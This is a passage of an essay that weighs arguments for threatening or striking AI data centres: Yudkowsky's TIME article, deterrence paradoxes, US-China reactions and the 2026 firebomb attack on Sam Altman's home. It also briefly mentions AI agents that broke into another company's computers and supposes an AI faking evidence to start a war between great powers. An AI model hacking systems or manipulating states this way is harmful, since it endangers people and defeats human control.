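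Kuwait is a better example than Poland, because American officials had given Saddam no clear warning. Britain had publicly guaranteed Poland's independence five months before the invasion, and Hitler's main doubt was whether Britain would keep its word, which plainer language would not have resolved.

This argument also applies more to governments than to writers, because writers cannot threaten anyone with military force. But writers can make a policy respectable enough for a government to adopt and announce. American politicians have argued for years, on television and in Congress, about whether to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. It would be strange to rule out the same debate about AI, particularly since officials could otherwise plan for force without hearing from the people who would suffer the retaliation.

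### How readers took the TIME article

The hostile coverage in 2023 included VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, which claimed that Yudkowsky wanted to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop their research. He had written about conventional airstrikes and about accepting a risk that the target would retaliate with nuclear weapons.

In his 2026 essay he also complains that opponents invented quotations in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" data centres. The complaint about "nuking" is fair, because using nuclear weapons would be a completely different proposal. "Bombing" a data centre is much closer to destroying it by airstrike, though he is right that the word "rogue" matters, since it limits the strikes to projects that defy a ban. According to the forum comment with his replies, some readers of LessWrong, a site he founded, also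 seem to have got the wrong impression without any help from his critics. The article did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and anyone who publishes such a statement should expect most people to see it first in a headline.

VICE also objected that if the United States bombed a data centre in China, or China bombed one in Texas, the result would be a war. This objection does not depend on the misreading. The story's dismissal of AI systems as "stochastic parrots", programs that only imitate patterns in text, was less persuasive. That view was common in early 2023 but is hard to apply to agents that broke into another company's computers in 2026.

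The most careful criticism came from people who shared some of Yudkowsky's worries. One critic asked readers to imagine that Xi Jinping decides AI is a danger to everyone and says China will bomb data centres in Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantles OpenAI within six months. The critic saw less than a 1 per cent chance that the United States would comply. Americans would suspect a bluff and expect that giving in would invite more ultimatums. They would more likely speed up their AI research, give less attention to safety and move their data centres somewhere harder to hit. China would then have to back down or start a war, and neither would reduce the danger from AI.

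The critic had three further objections:

- A world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have better options, such as spending trillions on safety research or cutting a hold-out off from chips and the internet.
- It would be wrong to bomb a country like Uganda for building an AI to cure a local disease, under a treaty it had never signed.
- An AI that wanted to destroy humanity could fake evidence of a secret data centre and let the great powers attack each other.

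The critic conceded that the proposal might make sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, thinks catastrophe is nearly certain.

One reader answered that Yudkowsky had only described how to enforce a treaty, and that states sometimes back treaties with force. Another replied that most treaties rely on milder penalties, such as trade sanctions or the other side's freedom to break the treaty too. The second reader is right about ordinary treaties, but these penalties come after a violation, and they may not deter a government that expects superintelligence to make it too powerful to punish.

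The ultimatum is a fair test of a threat between two great powers, but a less fair test of Yudkowsky's plan, in which a coalition makes the threat after accepting the same ban itself. If the United States faced every other major power, and all of them had closed their own data centres, it would have more reason to comply than if it faced China alone, though it might still refuse.

The forum commenter feared instead that AI companies would decide Yudkowsky was a lunatic and stop listening to anyone who worked on AI safety. There is little sign that this happened. Two months after the TIME article, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes the statement and notes that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been writing similar things since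 2015. Yudkowsky reports that American politicians later asked his opinion of a proposed ban on new data centres, and that they added limits on chip exports after he pointed out that a national ban would not be enough. He thinks his advice may have made a difference. The article may still have lost the cause some supporters, but it didn't stop company heads and politicians from discussing the subject.

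### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Some people favour threatening AI projects but think that carrying out the threat would be a mistake, or even a crime. The philosopher Gregory Kavka examined this kind of position for nuclear weapons in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He describes a government that can probably prevent a terrible wrong only if it sincerely intends to retaliate in a way that would kill innocent people. The intention is very likely to deter the wrong, so the government will probably never retaliate. But if deterrence fails, retaliating would plainly be wrong.

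Most people believe that it is wrong to intend a wrong act. Kavka concludes that this cannot always be true, because the intention to retaliate itself protects people. He adds that a fully rational and moral government could not form this intention, because it would know that it would have no good reason to act on it when the time came. To protect its people, it would have to make itself less moral, for instance by putting someone more ruthless in charge of the missiles.

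The paradox could arise with AI. Suppose a government's rival is about to start a project with a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Bombing the project would certainly stop it but carry a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war. Assume for simplicity that the two outcomes are equally bad. Bombing would then be wrong, because it would double the danger. Now suppose that a threat to bomb would deter the rival 95 times out of 100. The government would have to bomb in only 5 per cent of cases, so the overall chance of nuclear war would be 5 per cent of 20 per cent, or 1 per cent. The threat would cut the danger from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, even though carrying it out would be a mistake.

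With these figures, the threat is better than doing nothing if it works more than half the time. A 95 per cent success rate would be optimistic for MAIM, because governments might be unable to detect a sprint for superintelligence or agree on a red line. A bluff would be safer still, as long as the rival never guessed that the government planned to back down. The remaining danger would then be 5 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent.

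That last condition is a serious problem for anyone who wants to argue for the threat in public. An American who writes that the United States should threaten to bomb Chinese data centres but must never do it gives China a reason not to believe the threat. To avoid weakening the threat, the writer would have to hide the belief that it must never be carried out, which would mislead readers at home as well as abroad.

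Yudkowsky avoids the paradox because he thinks the coalition should carry out the strike if its warning fails. He also doesn't excuse the threat on the grounds that the strike would probably never be needed. In his Twitter replies he calls making such a threat "not very morally distinct" from acting on it, though he grants that Orwell would have cared more about how many people actually died. Kavka's argument suggests that Yudkowsky judges threats too harshly. In the example, threatening carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 20 per cent for bombing. But a person who supports the threat still shares responsibility for that 1 per cent risk.

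### How a rival hears it

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the RAND version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, concludes that the probability of a preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms. But the odds depend on what leaders believe. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI, summarizes RAND's answer as saying that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

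Clark thinks this puts people who work on AI policy in a dilemma. They can explain to governments how much AI may change the world, or they can mostly keep quiet and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. He expects most people to say that not informing governments is crazy, but he isn't certain that they're right.

Arguing for war is more likely to backfire than only warning about AI. Advocates of war have to persuade leaders that AGI is close and that whoever builds it may become unstoppable. A leader might accept this but ignore the risk of machines escaping human control, and so want to win the race or attack whoever was winning it. A warning that focuses on loss of control is safer because it makes AGI look less attractive to everyone.

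Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. If the United States built AGI first, the more likely attack would therefore be an American one on Chinese projects about to catch up. This gives Chinese planners some reason to take American proposals for strikes on their data centres seriously.

Such proposals could also change China's aims. Stokes's own report for CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not, and may never be, the "North Star" for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley. If Chinese leaders learn that Americans think AGI is worth a war, they may decide they have undervalued it. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

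The Chinese newspaper Global Times reacted to the report by calling talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It pointed out that Kurt Campbell, one of CNAS's founders, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and warned that Stokes's ideas might also reach government. It took Stokes's remark about working backwards from the science to policy as an admission that he had always wanted to influence policy. It also argued that the global digital order would collapse if countries could label one another's supercomputers, chip plants and power grids strategic threats.

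A state newspaper treated a suggestion for a planning exercise as a preview of American policy, which is roughly what critics of such talk would predict. But the report also supported the newspaper's long-standing complaint that the United States wants to contain Chinese technology, and gave it a chance to promote open international cooperation on AI. Its anger is therefore poor evidence of how frightened the Chinese government was. Kankan News, a Shanghai outlet, was more scornful than alarmed. It interviewed Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in the city, under a headline that blamed the "wild talk" of attacking data centres on American anxiety.

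The reaction elsewhere is harder to judge. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), states that the proposal was widely criticised as reckless, but an AI wrote that summary. Global Times complained that the mainstream American media had largely ignored the report.

The report did not visibly damage diplomacy. Two weeks after it came out, the two governments were quarrelling about whether Chinese companies had copied the abilities of American AI models. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry still called for more cooperation on AI, and that the subject was expected to come up when Trump met Xi. The AI channel between the two countries followed later that month. But a speech by an American president along the same lines could do far more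 harm than a report by a former official, and outsiders cannot see whether Chinese military planners have already drawn their own conclusions.

Even a very small effect of public talk on the chance of war would matter. In the earlier break-even calculation, a war over AI would kill 400 million people in expectation. If public talk raised the chance of such a war by a tenth of a percentage point, it would cause 400,000 deaths on average. It would offset those deaths if it also lowered the chance of extinction by 0.005 percentage points. Nobody could detect either change by studying editorials and summits, so the evidence here cannot settle whether the talk does more good than harm. A writer can reduce the danger by discussing the risk of war without recommending threats, as *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* does in its case for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

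### Private violence

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, starting a small fire but injuring nobody. Less than an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters. According to Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026), prosecutors allege that he had hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. He was carrying a document about "our impending extinction" by AI. According to Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity*, the document advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses.

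He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, and also faces federal charges. By June his lawyers were asking the state court to send him for mental-health treatment instead of trying him, according to SFist's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that more details about his mental health came out at a hearing in July.

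Other threats have had a mixture of motives. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby five days after the attack on Altman's house and said that one of its executives was "going to be killed". He told a guard that he needed to warn someone, and left without violence or arrest. Another man, who had applied for a job at the company under a false name, allegedly threatened to skin its employees' children because he believed it had stolen from him. Late in 2026 South Korean police raided the home of a man who had told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he would blow up the company's headquarters. AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he seems to have been joking after losing patience with Claude's answers. Two days after the petrol bomb,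 two people in a car apparently fired a shot near Altman's house. Thubron presents this as a second attack on Altman, but OpenAI said the incident had nothing to do with him.

Of these cases, only the petrol bomb attack has a documented connection to fear of extinction, and nobody has shown that talk of airstrikes or war played any part in it. The suspect had joined the online forum of the campaign group PauseAI about two years earlier. The group says that he posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as ambiguous. FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* notes that it remains unclear what made him turn to violence. The 2024 killing of a health-insurance executive may have influenced him. The Wall Street Journal has reported that he called online for "Luigi-ing" technology executives, a reference to that killing.

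Some people blame Yudkowsky anyway. In a debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about AI risk, the AI engineer John Alioto argued that the TIME article was violent rhetoric and helped create the climate for the attack. Shapira answered that warning of extinction and asking for an enforced treaty is not a call for lawless violence. If frightening language about AI is to blame, Altman and the other chief executives who have used it for a decade share the blame. After the attack, Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric".

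PauseAI and other groups that campaign about the danger of AI condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation have no place in the debate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that such violence would be immoral even if it worked. He asked people who share his fears to stop calling AI developers murderers or saying that they had brought the attack on themselves. He still thinks it is acceptable to say that superintelligence would kill everyone, because that is a claim about cause and effect, not an accusation.

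Mowshowitz also collected messages taunting the campaigners for staying peaceful. One asked a leading activist why she did not bomb a data centre if stopping AI was so important. Another accused a campaigner of defending nuclear strikes on other countries to stop superintelligence, and said that such views justified any kind of violence. A person does not have to be mentally ill to follow that reasoning, so those who argue for force need an answer to it.

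Yudkowsky's main argument against private violence is that it would not work. If someone killed a chief executive, the board would appoint another. If one company closed, others would buy its chips, and if a researcher died just before making a discovery, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. He argues that only a worldwide ban could stop superintelligence. He adds that state force in a well-run country is predictable, because people know the law and can avoid punishment by obeying it. They have no such way to avoid being attacked by a stranger with a petrol bomb.

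The evidence on protest mostly supports him. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of violent ones. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed research on protests was 80 per cent confident that violent protests do not work, but only 40 per cent confident that they backfire. Another commenter objected that successful violent movements later play down their violence, which would bias such comparisons.

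Yudkowsky's argument supports enforcing a worldwide ban. It also counts against a war with a single rival, including one fought to stay ahead in AI, because the attacker's own AI companies would keep running.

His distinction between lawful and unlawful force is weaker. One commenter replied that states can be as unpredictable as private attackers, and that Parliament had good grounds for using force against Charles I because the king was the one breaking the rules. The distinction also fits his own proposal badly, because no treaty could make it lawful to bomb a country that had never joined. Such a strike could be predictable if the coalition announced it well in advance, which would make it very different from a petrol bomb, but it would still be illegal.

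### When one person can decide for everyone

Anyone can publish an argument for war, whatever other people think of the idea. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argue that if several well-meaning people can each take a step on their own, it will be taken as soon as one of them thinks it is a good idea. That person is also the one most likely to have overestimated its benefits. As the number of people who could act grows, it becomes more likely that someone acts when they shouldn't.

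Suppose ten analysts have each thought of the same argument for attacking a rival's AI project, and that publishing it would in fact do more harm than good. Each is careful and has only a 10 per cent chance of misjudging this. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

If they agreed to publish only when at least six of the ten were in favour, the chance would fall to about 1 in 7,000. These figures hold only if the analysts' mistakes are independent. Analysts who read the same books and talk to the same people will often make the same mistake, which makes a vote less of a safeguard.

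Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others would decide. They could discuss the idea first, hold a vote, or treat the fact that nobody else has acted as a warning. Yudkowsky, MIRI, and Hendrycks and colleagues all take the danger of superintelligence very seriously, and all stopped short of recommending a great-power war. Someone tempted to recommend one should count that as evidence against doing so.

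Too much deference can also suppress useful arguments. Suppose instead that publishing would do good, that any of the ten analysts can veto it, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting. A useful argument then has the same 65 per cent chance of never appearing. Some of those with a veto might also work for AI companies or hope to. A majority vote avoids both problems better than a rule that lets any one person publish or veto. The curse also matters less for ideas that are already public. Another essay on bombing data centres would add little to what TIME published in 2023, whereas a detailed list of targets, or an endorsement by a serving minister, would add a lot.

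Private violence is an extreme case of the same problem. If a million people come to believe that AI may kill everyone, and each has a one in a million chance of deciding to attack someone over it, the chance of at least one attack is about 63 per cent. No movement of that size can prevent every attack, and it would be unreasonable to demand that it stay silent until it can. But a writer with a large audience therefore cannot rely on the good sense of the average reader. Anyone who argues that governments should use force should at least explain, in the same article, why the argument doesn't justify private violence.
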